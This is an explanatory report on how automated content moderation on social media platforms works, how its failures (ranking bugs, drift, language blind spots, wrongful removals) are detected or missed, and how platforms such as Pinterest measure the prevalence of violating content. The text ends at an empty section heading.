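# Would failures of AI content moderation be detected, and how do long-term harms escape notice?

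## How automated moderation of a feed works and what counts as a failure

A social media feed is the list of posts that a platform such as Facebook, TikTok or X shows a user who opens the app. Software chooses and orders the posts. Content moderation means enforcing the platform's rules on those posts by deleting some, showing others to fewer people and suspending accounts. People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, according to their owner, Meta, whose thousands of human reviewers could not read them all. Classifiers therefore do most of the moderation. A classifier is a model that scores how likely a post is to break a given rule, and a large platform runs many of them, including separate ones for hate speech, nudity and scams.

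Whether anyone would notice a moderation failure depends a great deal on where in the process it happens, so it helps to follow one post through.

### From upload to feed

Suppose a user uploads a photograph with a caption that insults a religious group. (The scores and ranks in this example are illustrative.) The check that takes the least computation looks for copies. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes hashing, which turns an image or video into a string of characters so that a computer can recognise near-copies of material the platform has already judged. Hashing works very well on exact repeats but badly when a small change alters the meaning. *How enforcement technology works* (Meta, 2022) gives the example of a screenshot of a false health headline. Changing two words makes the headline true, but the software can barely distinguish the two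 pictures.

Our photograph matches nothing, so the classifiers score it, and the hate speech classifier returns 0.83. At Meta, one model makes the prediction, and a separate enforcement system then decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human. That decision depends on a threshold, the score above which the system acts on a post. There is often more than one. Kayyali describes hate speech classifiers that send a post to a reviewer at a lower level of confidence and remove it automatically only at a very high one. *Lost in Moderation*, a 2025 audit of commercial moderation services, describes a similar system in which only posts close to the threshold reach a person. If the platform removes posts at 0.95 and reviews them at 0.70, ours goes to a reviewer.

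While the post waits, it stays up but is probably demoted, which means the platform shows it to fewer people. Engineers also call this downranking. Under Meta's *Content Likely Violating our Community Standards*, the company demotes posts that its systems predict are violations and removes them if it confirms the prediction. According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, the strength of the demotion depends on the confidence of the prediction and the author's past violations, among other things. Meta also demotes material that breaks no rule, such as clickbait. Users can turn off many of these demotions, according to Meta's *Lowering distribution of problematic content* (2024).

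Demotion happens inside the ranking formula. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, reconstructs how such formulas work. The software first cuts the available posts down to a few hundred candidates. For each one it predicts how likely this particular user is to like it, comment on it or share it. The version that Facebook introduced in 2018 was roughly:

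score = (sum of weight × predicted probability, over each type of interaction) × closeness of user and author

The platform then orders the feed from the highest score to the lowest, with some adjustments for variety. *An end to shadow banning?* (Leerssen, 2023) defines demotion as a change that the platform makes to such a score after calculating it. The simplest change is a multiplier. Our post scores 12, so a multiplier of 0.5 lowers its score to 6 and moves it from fourth place to sixtieth. Few people scroll that far. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

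The total reach a demoted post loses is hard to predict, because users who don't see it don't pass it on either. In the Knight essay's simulation, cutting the chance that a user sees a post by 10% barely changed its total reach, but cutting it by 20% shrank the reach tenfold. Although the simulation is a toy model, it gives some reason to doubt that a small error in a demotion setting has a small effect.

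Eventually the post reaches the front of the queue. Meta's *How review teams work* describes routing by language and subject, with hard cases going up to specialists. This stage is slow compared with everything before it. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, a study of a smaller platform, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), even uses the delay to guess who made a decision: labels that arrive in bulk within seconds are probably automatic, and labels that take hours or days probably involved people. (That division of labour is shifting, as platforms start to give language models work that reviewers used to do.)

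If the reviewer removes the post, its author can appeal. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to run an internal complaints process and to allow outside dispute settlement. An internal appeal is a limited check. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out that the second review uses the same policy, training and tools as the first, so a reversal means the platform has conceded a mistake by its own standards. If the rule itself is wrong, both reviews will be wrong.

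### Counting the errors

A moderation system can make two basic errors. A missed violation, or false negative, is a rule-breaking post that the system leaves alone. A wrongful action, or false positive, is a removal, demotion or ban applied to a post or account that broke no rule. In a hypothetical example, a platform has 1,000,000 posts, of which 0.5% break a rule. Its classifier catches 90% of the violating posts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, and the platform acts on every flag.

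| | System acts | System does nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post breaks a rule | 4,500 caught | 500 missed violations | 5,000 |
| Post breaks no rule | 4,975 wrongful actions | 990,025 correctly left up | 995,000 |
| Total | 9,475 | 990,525 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of violating posts that the classifier catches, here 4,500 out of 5,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of the system's actions that were correct, here 4,500 out of 9,475, or about 47%. More than half of the system's actions are therefore mistakes, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one in 200 innocent posts. This happens because there are 199 innocent posts for every violating one, so even a low error rate produces more wrong actions than correct ones. If violations were ten times rarer and the classifier stayed the same, precision would drop to about 8%.

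Overall accuracy, the share of all posts that the system handled correctly, is 99.45% here. A system that did nothing would score 99.5%. This is why Kayyali warns that a platform could call a classifier "99% accurate" and mean almost anything.

Another popular figure has a similar problem. In 2023 Meta reported that, for most types of violation, its technology found more than 90% of the content it acted on before any user reported it. This figure doesn't measure recall, because it leaves out violating posts that nobody caught. A classifier that found only ten of 5,000 violating posts would score 100% if no user reported the others.

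Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Suppose the platform requires more confidence before acting, and recall falls to 60% while the false positive rate falls to 0.05% (again illustrative). Wrongful actions drop from 4,975 to about 500, precision rises to about 86%, and missed violations quadruple to 2,000. Meta moved in this direction in January 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that its filters would need "much higher confidence before taking down content". Meta accepted more missed violations as a result, so they reflect a decision rather than a malfunction, though that difference may not matter to the people who see the posts.

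Real classifiers can perform much worse than the one in the table. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from a single day in September 2022. On average, 0.29% were hateful. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall, largely because tweets that are offensive but not hateful look similar to hateful ones. On average, about half the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. These averages imply that roughly one in 22 tweets in that top group is hateful, which is far too few to justify automatic removal but enough to make the group worth sending to human reviewers.

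The table assumes that somebody knows which 5,000 posts break the rules. In practice, people have to supply reference labels, the judgements a platform treats as correct when it checks a classifier's decisions. Tonneau and colleagues collected three judgements per tweet and found that annotators agree only moderately about what counts as hateful. The 500 missed violations are also scattered among 990,525 posts on which the system did nothing, so a reviewer picking from those posts at random would have to read about 2,000 on average to find one.

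Also, the table counts posts, but harm depends more on views. A missed violation counts once whether three people or three million see it. A violating view occurs each time a user is shown a post that breaks the rules, and prevalence is the share of all views that are violating views. Estimating prevalence requires a different kind of sample.

### Who can see which error

People whose content is wrongly removed have good reason to complain, and they can usually tell that something has happened. Leerssen explains that removal stops all engagement at once, so all but the least popular authors soon realise that something is wrong. They can check by logging out or asking a friend to look.

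A friend who looks for a demoted post will still find it. Fewer people see the post, but reach varies widely even without demotion. The Knight essay cites research on TikTok in which an account's most viewed video was on average 64 times as popular as its median one. An author whose latest post does a tenth as well as usual can't tell whether demotion or chance is the reason, and some authors will wrongly conclude that they were demoted. Leerssen notes that researchers have caught drastic cases by using bots or volunteers to collect ranking data at scale, but most users can't do that, and gradual demotion would be harder to detect.

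The EU's Digital Services Act tries to close this gap. It lists demotion alongside removal as a form of content moderation (Council of the EU, 2022). Article 17 requires platforms to send the author a statement of reasons for either, with a narrow exception for deceptive commercial spam. Where platforms comply, authors learn that a post was demoted, but readers do not.

When moderation misses a violation, no one is notified, and the person who posted it has no reason to appeal. Some readers will report the post, but they can't tell whether the classifier gave it a low score, the enforcement system failed to act on a high score, or a tired reviewer approved it. A failure to demote a post is even harder for readers to notice, because they would have to know how far down the feed the post belonged, and the feed doesn't show that.

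### Four kinds of failure

The same 500 missed violations could come about in quite different ways, and the way matters for whether anyone finds them.

A software fault can stop enforcement, as the Facebook ranking fault of 2021–22 did. Because prediction and action are separate systems, the classifier might pass every accuracy test during the fault while the posts it flagged still went out with no reduction in reach, so checking only the classifier would not reveal the problem. But a fault like this usually has a definite start, so investigators can compare the periods before and after it.

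Drift is a change over time in posts, rules or models that gradually makes a classifier less accurate. Slang changes and drug sellers invent new code words, and Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* lists both among the developments its systems must adapt to. Drift also occurs when a platform rewrites a rule but the classifier keeps enforcing the old one. If recall in the table fell by one percentage point a month, missed violations would rise from 500 to 1,100 in a year, but no single month's change would look alarming.

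Blind spots are another kind of failure, present from the first day. Language is the usual example. Tonneau and colleagues found detection especially poor in non-European languages. Kayyali cites leaked Facebook documents about Afghanistan, where the company had not properly translated many of its hate speech categories into local languages and automation took down only 0.2% of hate speech. Blind spots can also lead to wrongful removals. According to the same leak, algorithms looking for terrorist content in Arabic wrongly deleted non-violent posts 77% of the time.

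A high average can easily hide this kind of failure. Suppose that 250 of the 5,000 violating posts in the table are in a language the classifier can't process, and it misses all of them. If it catches 4,500 of the other 4,750, overall recall is still 90%, but recall for posts in that language is zero. Monitoring for changes won't reveal the failure either, because recall in that language hasn't changed.

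The remaining kind of failure is the most awkward, because the system does what its designers specified and the specification is the problem. When Facebook rebuilt its ranking in 2018 around "meaningful social interactions", its stated aim was to show more content from friends and family and less from media and brands. The Knight essay, drawing on company descriptions and leaked documents, reports that content provoking outrage and division gained reach instead. Much of that content presumably broke no rule. Every post could be classified correctly and the harm would still occur, so checking classifiers against reference labels would not reveal it. Somebody has to measure the effect on people and argue that it is bad.

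From outside, it can be difficult to tell whether hateful posts stay up because of a poor classifier or because of how the company allocates its moderation resources. Tonneau and colleagues found that 80% of the hateful tweets in their sample were still online five months later. They attributed this mainly to resource allocation, since the classifier's scores were good enough to direct human reviewers to most of the hate.

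### Five moments in the life of a failure

The question "How long did it last?" can have several correct answers, so a company or a critic can pick the one that suits them. In an illustrative case, a fault begins on 1 March. An analyst notices an odd rise in user reports on 5 April, engineers trace the problem to a change in the ranking code on 20 June and fix it on 27 June, and the company tells the public on 10 October. The fault lasted 118 days. Time to detection, which runs from the start of a fault until somebody notices that something is wrong, was 35 days. The company told the public 223 days after the fault began.

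The longest internal delay in this example is the 76 days between noticing the harm and finding its cause. Establishing which system or change caused an observed harm is called attribution. Noticing a harm doesn't guarantee attribution, because reports may also rise after an election, a war or the addition of a new reporting button. The fault continues while people argue about the cause.

The moments needn't come in order. Engineers may end a problem by undoing a recent update, without learning what caused it. Outsiders may notice a problem long before the company admits it. Kayyali recounts that advocates from Arabic-speaking countries complained for several years that Meta was removing too many posts containing "shaheed", which has several meanings but is often translated as "martyr". Meta eventually told its Oversight Board, the body that reviews its moderation decisions, that this was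 the most moderated word on its platforms. The first moment of a blind spot is the system's launch, but drift may have no first moment that anyone could date.

Companies can be slow to disclose changes even when nothing has gone wrong and they have little to hide. In October 2024, Meta added an entry to its *Content Distribution Guidelines*, the public log of changes to its demotion rules, disclosing that it had not used its demotion on fake accounts since 2022. Meta explained in the entry that this update had been missing from the log.

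## How long known failures lasted and who noticed them

Outsiders know about the Facebook ranking fault of 2021–22 because The Verge, a technology news site, obtained an internal report that Facebook engineers wrote about it. Few moderation failures have such a complete timeline.

### The Facebook ranking fault

According to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), a bug entered Facebook's software in 2019 and had no noticeable effect for about two years. In October 2021, engineers saw a sudden surge of misinformation in the News Feed, Facebook's main feed. The feed was spreading posts from accounts that it should have been demoting for repeated misinformation, based on reviews by outside fact-checkers. Views of those posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide.

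The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge died down after a few weeks, then kept returning until they fixed the bug on 11 March 2022. They also discovered that the system had failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media, which Facebook had recently promised to stop recommending because of the invasion of Ukraine, though deletion still worked. The engineers called the episode a "massive ranking failure" and estimated that it had exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks".

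The 30% applies to views of posts from repeat offenders, not to harmful content in general, as The Verge clarified on the day it published. The 50% is presumably the largest share of views the fault could have affected. It doesn't mean that half of what people saw was harmful.

Meta acknowledged the bug but disputed its seriousness. Its spokesman, Joe Osborne, told The Verge that the company had "detected inconsistencies in downranking on five separate occasions", which coincided with small, temporary increases in internal metrics. He said the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on those metrics. TechHQ reported that he also complained that The Verge had "vastly overstated" the bug, since only a "very small" number of posts are eligible for demotion. Carpenter (2022) pointed out in the Fortune column *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage* that Osborne gave no data to support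 this.

Osborne and the engineers could both be right. Suppose that repeat offenders normally account for 0.2% of views (an illustrative figure). A 30% rise takes them to 0.26%, an extra six views in every 10,000, which would hardly show on a chart of everything people see. But people still saw the extra posts, and the company's main metrics are a poor way to find faults too small to move them.

The bug was in the software for 26 to 38 months, depending on when in 2019 it was introduced. The visible harm lasted 131 to 161 days, depending on when in October it began. The engineers seem to have noticed the surge soon after it started, so they probably spent most of those days tracing its cause.

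The two-year gap probably made the cause hard to find. When a chart jumps in October, engineers naturally suspect the changes they made that month, and this bug was much older. Something must have triggered it that autumn, but The Verge's account doesn't explain what. The pauses can't have helped either, because a surge that subsides by itself looks resolved, and engineers can't test a repair until it returns.

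The public found out on 31 March, 20 days after the repair. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's Civic Integrity team, told The Verge that bugs in such a large system are inevitable, but asked of accidents like this one, "How would we even know?"

### A sudden flood and a steady supply

Users noticed almost at once when Reels, Instagram's feed of short clips, started recommending extremely violent videos in late February 2025. 404 Media's *Instagram 'Error' Turned Reels Into Neverending Scroll of Murder, Gore, and Violence* describes a reader whose feed was "typically dogs and bikes" until it filled with killings and fatal accidents. The reader let the reporter log in to his account and scroll for about 15 minutes. The reporter saw a few dogs and bikes, but the vast majority of the videos were behind a "sensitive content" warning.

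Judging by the warnings, Instagram had recognised most of these videos as disturbing but recommended them anyway, so the failure was probably in how the system used its predictions, not in the predictions themselves. The Korea Times (2025) reported that even users who had turned on the sensitive-content filter complained about violent videos.

Meta apologised on Thursday 27 February and said it had fixed the error. Complaints had begun on Tuesday or Wednesday, depending on the press account. Duffy (2025), in *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels*, reported that Meta would not explain the cause, though it said the error was unrelated to the looser moderation policies it had announced in January. The company didn't say how many people had seen the videos. We therefore know less about this fault than about the one at Facebook, even though millions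 of people could have seen it.

The flood stood out because it differed from what users normally saw, while a steady supply of the same material attracted much less notice. Between February and April 2025, CBS News found more than 600 Instagram accounts that posted real violence packaged as short meme videos. Users said they had been seeing such videos against their wishes before and after the February incident. Instagram was also suggesting more than 300 accounts whose posts it had previously flagged as sensitive. Meta told CBS News that its policy is not to recommend violent content.

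A student who ran more than 40 of these pages told CBS News that he started his own after noticing in July 2024 that such pages were gaining hundreds of thousands of followers. So at least one person had spotted the pattern seven months before the reporters began counting, but he was making money from it. Nobody can say when this failure began, or even whether all of it was a failure, since Meta's rules allow many graphic videos to stay up behind a warning.

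### Nine months of advertisements

On 5 August 2026, WIRED reported that Meta's apps had carried more than 50 ads containing AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Meta reviews ads before they run, which ought to make them easier to police than ordinary posts. The ads dated from November 2025 to August 2026, according to Engadget's *Meta apps displayed ads that contained AI-generated CSAM*. Researchers at the Tech Transparency Project, part of a Washington watchdog group, found them in Meta's Ad Library, the company's public ad database.

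The Tech Transparency Project published a larger count on 8 September. *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* lists 332 ads, most of which used AI to turn a photograph of a child into sexual imagery. Some of the photographs were of real, identifiable children. The San Francisco City Attorney's office independently checked many of the ads, according to *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Chiu, 2026).

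Meta did notice some of the ads during the nine months. By 1 September it had removed 183 of the 332 from the library, some of them before any journalist asked. But it seems to have missed the pattern. Its violation notices on 113 of the ads cited rules about adult content or gave a generic reason, without mentioning children. Meta corrected these notices after the researchers pointed them out. If its staff were tracking child exploitation in ads by counting those labels, they would have missed about a third of these cases even after removing the ads.

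Reporting the ads did little. The researchers reported 129 of them while they were still running, and Meta took at least a week to review the reports. It replied that 73 of the ads broke no rule and that it had already removed the other 56. One ad had reached four users in the EU when the researchers reported it, and it reached another 330 before Meta took it down. Meta also removed one ad but cleared an identical copy, although hashing is best at matching copies.

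Meta again argued that few people had been affected. In a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026), spokesman Andy Stone said that most of the ads had fewer than 200 impressions and that advertisers had spent less than $5,000 on them in total. This fits the researchers' data, in which the ads reached more than 29,000 people in the EU, or roughly 90 per ad, and 6,800 in the UK. Figures for other countries aren't public, including the United States, where 262 of the ads also ran.

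The small audiences probably help to explain the delay. The flood in Reels hit many people on the same day, and they could compare their experiences online. These ads reached a few dozen or a few hundred people each, spread over months, and someone who saw one had no way of knowing there were hundreds more. Someone had to search the library to connect them.

The nine-month figure is also uncertain at both ends. The oldest ad in the first batch dates from November 2025, but the problem may have begun earlier. The library keeps European and British ads for a year, but most American ads disappear from it as soon as they stop running. In August, US Senator Warner (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask when Meta had identified each ad internally. Without those dates, the figure measures only how long an outside group took to notice the problem.

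Meta told WIRED that many of the ads predated new technology for blocking such material at upload, but the Tech Transparency Project later found hundreds more, and dozens were still running in the days after the group gave Meta its September findings. In July, the BBC had found Instagram ads in India that promoted child abuse material, and the Indian government had ordered Meta to remove such ads. Of the 84 ads on the researchers' list that ran in India, 78 ran after that order.

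In October, Meta announced further measures, including language models that look for innocent-seeming ads leading to illegal material, and sweeps for ads that its earlier systems had missed. Meta's *Measures We've Put in Place to Fight Child Exploitation* (2026) also reports that the company acted on 33.2 million pieces of child exploitation content between January and June 2026 and found over 97% of them before anyone reported them. Many of the researchers' ads ran during those months. The percentage, like Meta's similar figure from 2023, excludes content that nobody caught.

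### Two faults that removed innocent posts

People usually notice quickly when their posts vanish or when they lose an account, as many did in the wrongful bans of 2025–26. The company may not respond as quickly, as two faults from the spring of 2020 show.

On 17 March 2020, Facebook began blocking links to genuine news stories about the coronavirus, including some about school closures. Paul (2020), in *Facebook bug causes legitimate coronavirus posts to be marked as spam*, described widespread complaints from Facebook and Instagram users. Guy Rosen, Facebook's head of integrity, told a Twitter user that the company was working on the problem and blamed a bug in an anti-spam system. By 9:30 that evening he had announced that all the posts were restored, according to InsideHook's *Facebook Was Marking News Articles About Coronavirus as Spam*. The bug also affected posts on other subjects,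 according to PBS's *Facebook bug wrongly deleted authentic coronavirus news* (2020), but people were bound to notice missing news about the virus that week.

YouTube's fault took much longer to resolve. Its software was deleting comments that contained either of two Chinese insults for supporters or members of the Chinese Communist Party. According to Engadget, the comments disappeared within about 15 seconds, even when the writer had used the phrase positively. Users complained on YouTube's official help pages in October 2019. The company confirmed the mistake only after the human rights activist Jennifer Zeng documented the deletions in May 2020, the technology entrepreneur Palmer Luckey tweeted about them, and The Verge asked for an explanation. Tubefilter's *Deletion Of Comments Criticizing Chinese Government Was A Contextual Error, YouTube Says* (2020) quotes the company as saying it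 had "rolled out a fix", about seven months after the first complaints.

Commenters noticed the error, and several confirmed each other's experience on a page that YouTube runs. The Verge, in a passage quoted by OSNews, wrote that the error had gone "unnoticed for six months", but that could be true only of YouTube's staff. The complaints started before the pandemic, so they can't all be explained by YouTube's increased reliance on automated moderation during it.

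The difference may be due to who was complaining. The Facebook bug affected a huge number of people sharing the biggest story in the world, while the YouTube bug affected people writing two phrases in Chinese. Two cases can't prove it, but they suggest that the size and prominence of the affected group matter at least as much as how obvious the error is to its victims.

### Who noticed, and after how long

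| Failure | Who noticed, and how | Time until they noticed | Time from then to the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook ranking fault, 2019–22 | Facebook engineers, from a surge of misinformation in the feed | Two to three years from the arrival of the bug, but probably soon after its effects became visible | Four to five months |
| Violent videos in Instagram Reels, February 2025 | Users, from their own feeds | Probably hours, at most a few days | One or two days |
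| Ads with AI-generated child abuse imagery, 2025–26 | Tech Transparency Project, by searching the public ad library | Up to nine months from the oldest ad in the first batch | Unfixed a month after the first press report |
| Comments deleted on YouTube, 2019–20 | Commenters, who complained on the help pages | Unknown, because the start date is unknown | About seven months |
| News links blocked on Facebook, March 2020 | Users, who complained publicly | Probably hours | Same day |

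Outsiders noticed first in four of the five cases, but this isn't good evidence that engineers rarely find their own faults. Faults that engineers find and quietly repair don't normally make the news, while users and researchers tend to announce what they find. The Facebook case would be missing from the table if The Verge hadn't obtained the internal report.

In the table, the time until notice also has little to do with how bad the failures were. Most people would consider nine months of child abuse imagery worse than a day of blocked news links, but the blocked links were noticed within hours.

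### Why slow failures are missing from the record

A worse problem is that the table contains only failures that somebody found, and slow failures are the most likely to remain unnoticed. More research into known incidents wouldn't solve this.

Public catalogues of AI incidents have the same gap because they depend heavily on press reports. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs one. Its entry on the advertising case, *Meta Platforms Ran AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Ads Across Its Networks* (2026), dates from August 2026. Anyone who checked the catalogue that spring to see how often ad review fails would have found no sign of this case, although the failure was already several months old.

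Some illustrative numbers give an idea of how large the distortion could be. Suppose that 200 faults begin on the same day. Half of them are conspicuous, and each has a 50% chance per month of being noticed. The other half are quiet, with a 2% chance per month. The probability that a fault is still unnoticed after a year is:

- conspicuous fault: 0.5¹² ≈ 0.0002, or 0.02%
- quiet fault: 0.98¹² ≈ 0.78, or 78%

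After a year, then, people know about nearly all of the 100 conspicuous faults but only about 22 of the 100 quiet ones. The other 78 or so quiet faults are still active. Conspicuous faults make up about 82% of the known cases, although they are only half of all the faults.

The effect on average duration is even larger. Among the faults known after a year, the average time to detection is just under three months. Among all 200 it is 26 months, because conspicuous faults take two months on average to detect and quiet ones take 50. An estimate based on the known cases would therefore be too low by a factor of about nine. Even the 22 quiet faults in the record are misleading, because people happened to find them early, after about six months on average.

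Waiting longer helps only slowly, since conspicuous faults would still make up 59% of known faults after five years. Even that figure assumes that every quiet fault lasts until somebody finds it, which is too optimistic. Platforms replace their models and rewrite their code, so an unrelated update may end a fault that nobody knew about, and that fault may never be recorded, however much harm it did. Evidence also expires, as the ads in Meta's library do.

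The record also contains few very short failures. If engineers catch a bad update within 20 minutes and undo it, outsiders are unlikely to hear of it, and a very long failure may make a better news story than a short one. So it is hard to say how the typical fault compares with the five in the table. The missing slow cases matter far more for accumulated harm, though, because a fault that lasts 20 minutes has little time to do damage.

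The chance of discovering a real fault isn't constant, either. Facebook's bug was hard to notice for about two years, until something made it conspicuous in October 2021. If that hadn't happened, the bug might have stayed in the software until somebody replaced the code around it, and it would be missing from the table.

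## Measuring how often people see violating content

To find moderation failures that nobody has noticed, platforms usually draw a random sample of views, check each one against the rules and estimate prevalence, the percentage of views that went to violating content. According to Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), prevalence is the company's most important metric.

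### From a rule to an alarm

The measurement starts with a written rule precise enough that two people usually label the same post the same way. The rule also has to stay the same, because changing it changes the measured rate even if the feed does not change. YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records a slight rise in the share of violating views as a result.

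Next comes the sample. The platform samples views, so a post that a million people saw is a million times as likely to come up as a post that one person saw. A reviewer or a model labels each sampled post 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The quantity they are estimating is:

prevalence = sum of (views × label) ÷ sum of views

Both sums cover every post viewed in the period. If three posts get 900, 90 and 10 views and only the post with 10 views breaks a rule, a third of the posts violate the rules but prevalence is 1%.

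If every view had the same chance of selection, most labels would go to harmless content. Platforms therefore often sample more heavily where they expect violations and correct for this afterwards. Meta, for example, says that if violations were more common in Groups than in Feed, it would sample Groups at a higher rate.

Some illustrative numbers show how the correction works. Suppose a risk score marks 2% of views as risky. The team labels 5,000 risky views and finds 250 violations (5%), then labels 5,000 of the remaining views and finds one (0.02%). Violations make up 2.5% of the labels, but that figure is about 21 times too high, because the sample contains far too many risky views. Weighting each group by its real share of views gives:

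0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.02% ≈ 0.12%

The team then reports an interval, here roughly 0.08% to 0.16%. Intervals calculated this way should contain the true value about 95% of the time. A simple random sample would need about 28,000 labels (the "effective" number) to be as precise as these 10,000. However, the single violation from the low-risk group supplies a sixth of the estimate. If the labeller got that post wrong, the corrected estimate would be nearer 0.10%.

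The last step is to decide how large a change should trigger an alert, since estimates vary by chance even when nothing has changed. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest change that a measurement can reliably distinguish from chance. By the usual convention, a test should detect a true change of that size 80% of the time and raise a false alarm in only 5% of comparisons where nothing changed.

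An alarm can also miss a slow rise if it compares each week only with the week before. Suppose it goes off when average prevalence over the last seven days is 6% above the average for the previous seven. If prevalence jumps by 30%, the alarm should go off on the second day. If prevalence rises by 1% a week, it will increase by 68% in a year without setting off the alarm, except by chance. Comparing each week with a fixed baseline would catch the slow rise after about six weeks if the old and new labels were comparable, but often they aren't.

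### The price of measuring rare harm

The precision of an estimate depends mainly on how many violating views turn up in the sample. For a simple random sample, the margin of error as a fraction of the estimate is about:

1.96 ÷ √(number of violating views in the sample)

A margin of plus or minus 10% therefore requires about 384 violating views. If prevalence is 0.1%, one view in 1,000 is violating, so the team needs about 384,000 effective labels to get an interval of 0.09% to 0.11%. It needs about 38,000 at a prevalence of 1% and about 3.8 million at 0.01%. Halving the margin quadruples all of these numbers. If a reviewer takes 30 seconds per label (an illustrative figure), measuring prevalence once for one rule with 384,000 labels takes 3,200 hours, or 80 working weeks for one person.

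Labelling 4,000 views a day lets YouTube estimate the share of violating views well over a quarter but poorly for a single day. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google paid for, models a hypothetical day on which 0.2% of views were violating and reviewers labelled 4,000 of them, as YouTube's did. It follows YouTube in dividing the views into five groups, four by risk score and one for videos without a score. The day's estimate had a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points, which gives a margin of about ±0.11 points, more than half the figure itself. Over a quarter of 91 days, the margin shrinks to about ±0.01 points, which matches the margins YouTube reported at the time. A fault that raised prevalence by 30% for one day would add only 0.06 points, which is within the daily margin of error.

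For the rarest violations, reviewers may find too few examples to estimate prevalence, so Meta publishes only an upper limit. If reviewers label 7,500 randomly chosen views and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that prevalence is below about 0.04%. Prevalence could grow thirtyfold, from 0.001% to 0.03%, and the published limit might not change.

The ads with AI-generated child abuse imagery were far rarer still. They reached about 29,000 people in the EU over nine months. If people in the EU had a trillion views in that time (an illustrative figure that is probably too low) and each of the 29,000 saw one ad once, a random sample of 384,000 views would have had about a 1% chance of including one. The Tech Transparency Project found the ads by searching the ad library, which works much better for content that rare.

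### Pinterest's daily measurements

Labelling costs used to limit many platforms to monthly or quarterly studies of how often people see violating content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has measured this every day for over a year at the image-sharing platform Pinterest. Large language models do most of the labelling, at about 5% of the cost of human review.

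Each day the system lists every item that at least one user saw, along with its number of views. It then gives the item a sampling weight:

weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety classifiers. The constant gives even items with very low scores some chance of selection, and new items without a score can receive the day's median. The system draws a fixed number of items using these weights. A language model receives the policy and each item's images and text, then returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. The estimator divides each item's contribution by its probability of selection, as in the two-group example.

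The most important feature of the design is that the risk score is never used as a label. If a classifier's own labels were used to measure prevalence and it lost the ability to recognise some kind of scam, measured prevalence would fall as the scam spread. At Pinterest, a bad score only means that less useful items get labelled. Good scores save a lot of money on labelling. In three policy areas, weighting by risk put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as weighting by views alone. But weighting too heavily by risk makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items with extreme weights dominated the estimate.

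Dobi and colleagues also simulated what happens when the risk score goes stale. They created 300,000 artificial items, drew 10,000 labels at a time and repeated this 500 times for each level of drift:

| Drift in the risk score | Average error in the estimate | Width of the interval, compared with no drift | Violations in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2% | 1.00 | 1.9% |
| Moderate | 0.0% | 1.27 | 1.2% |
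| Severe | +0.2% | 1.63 | 0.8% |

The estimate became less precise but stayed right on average. This is reassuring about drift that makes all scores worse, as in the simulation, but a blind spot is a harder case. Suppose scammers find a style of post whose risk score is a hundred times lower than average, and these posts account for 0.02% of views (illustrative figures). Sampling by views alone, 10,000 daily labels would include about two of them. Sampling by risk, one would turn up about every 50 days. Because it carries a hundred times the normal weight, it would raise that day's estimate by a percentage point, which would look like a glitch. The long-run average would still be correct, but on most days the scam would contribute nothing to the estimate.

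Pinterest's alarms work on weekly averages. If the daily errors are independent, the minimum detectable effect for two separate weeks is about 0.76 times the daily margin of error. (The 0.76 combines the 5% and 80% conventions with the gain from averaging seven days.) Dobi and colleagues give these typical figures:

| Policy area | Labels per day | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0% |
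| B | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 5.0% |

Labeling 10,000 views a day may not be enough to detect a 5% change in a rare harm. If policy C covered 0.1% of views and risk weighting multiplied its share of the sample by 11, the labels would include about 110 violations a day. The daily margin of error would be at least ±19%, and the weekly minimum detectable effect would be about 14%. Policy C probably covers closer to 1% of views, but Pinterest keeps the absolute levels confidential.

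When a weekly change exceeds the minimum detectable effect, the system alerts the person on call. Before treating the change as real, staff run the labelling again on the same items and send the violations that contributed most to the estimate to policy experts. If the labeller caused the change, staff re-estimate its error rates and correct the estimates for the affected days. Experts also examine widely seen violations that recur from day to day and decide whether each reflects an ambiguous policy, a new threat or a labelling mistake.

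This seems sensible because labelling mistakes tend to raise the figure for a rare harm. But if a labeller gradually stopped recognising one kind of violation, the figure would fall, which would look like an improvement.

Dobi and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Daily intervals are still wide for very rare violations. Policies, prompts and language models all change, so staff sometimes have to relabel old samples to keep the series comparable. In many policy areas, inconsistent labels and shifts in what people post about cause more of the daily variation than sampling error does, and buying more labels fixes neither problem. The formula for the minimum detectable effect therefore gives a best case, which Pinterest checks against past data. The paper's evidence concerns precision and cost. It doesn't describe a moderation failure that the system caught, so we don't know how quickly the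 system would find one in practice.

### When the labels are wrong

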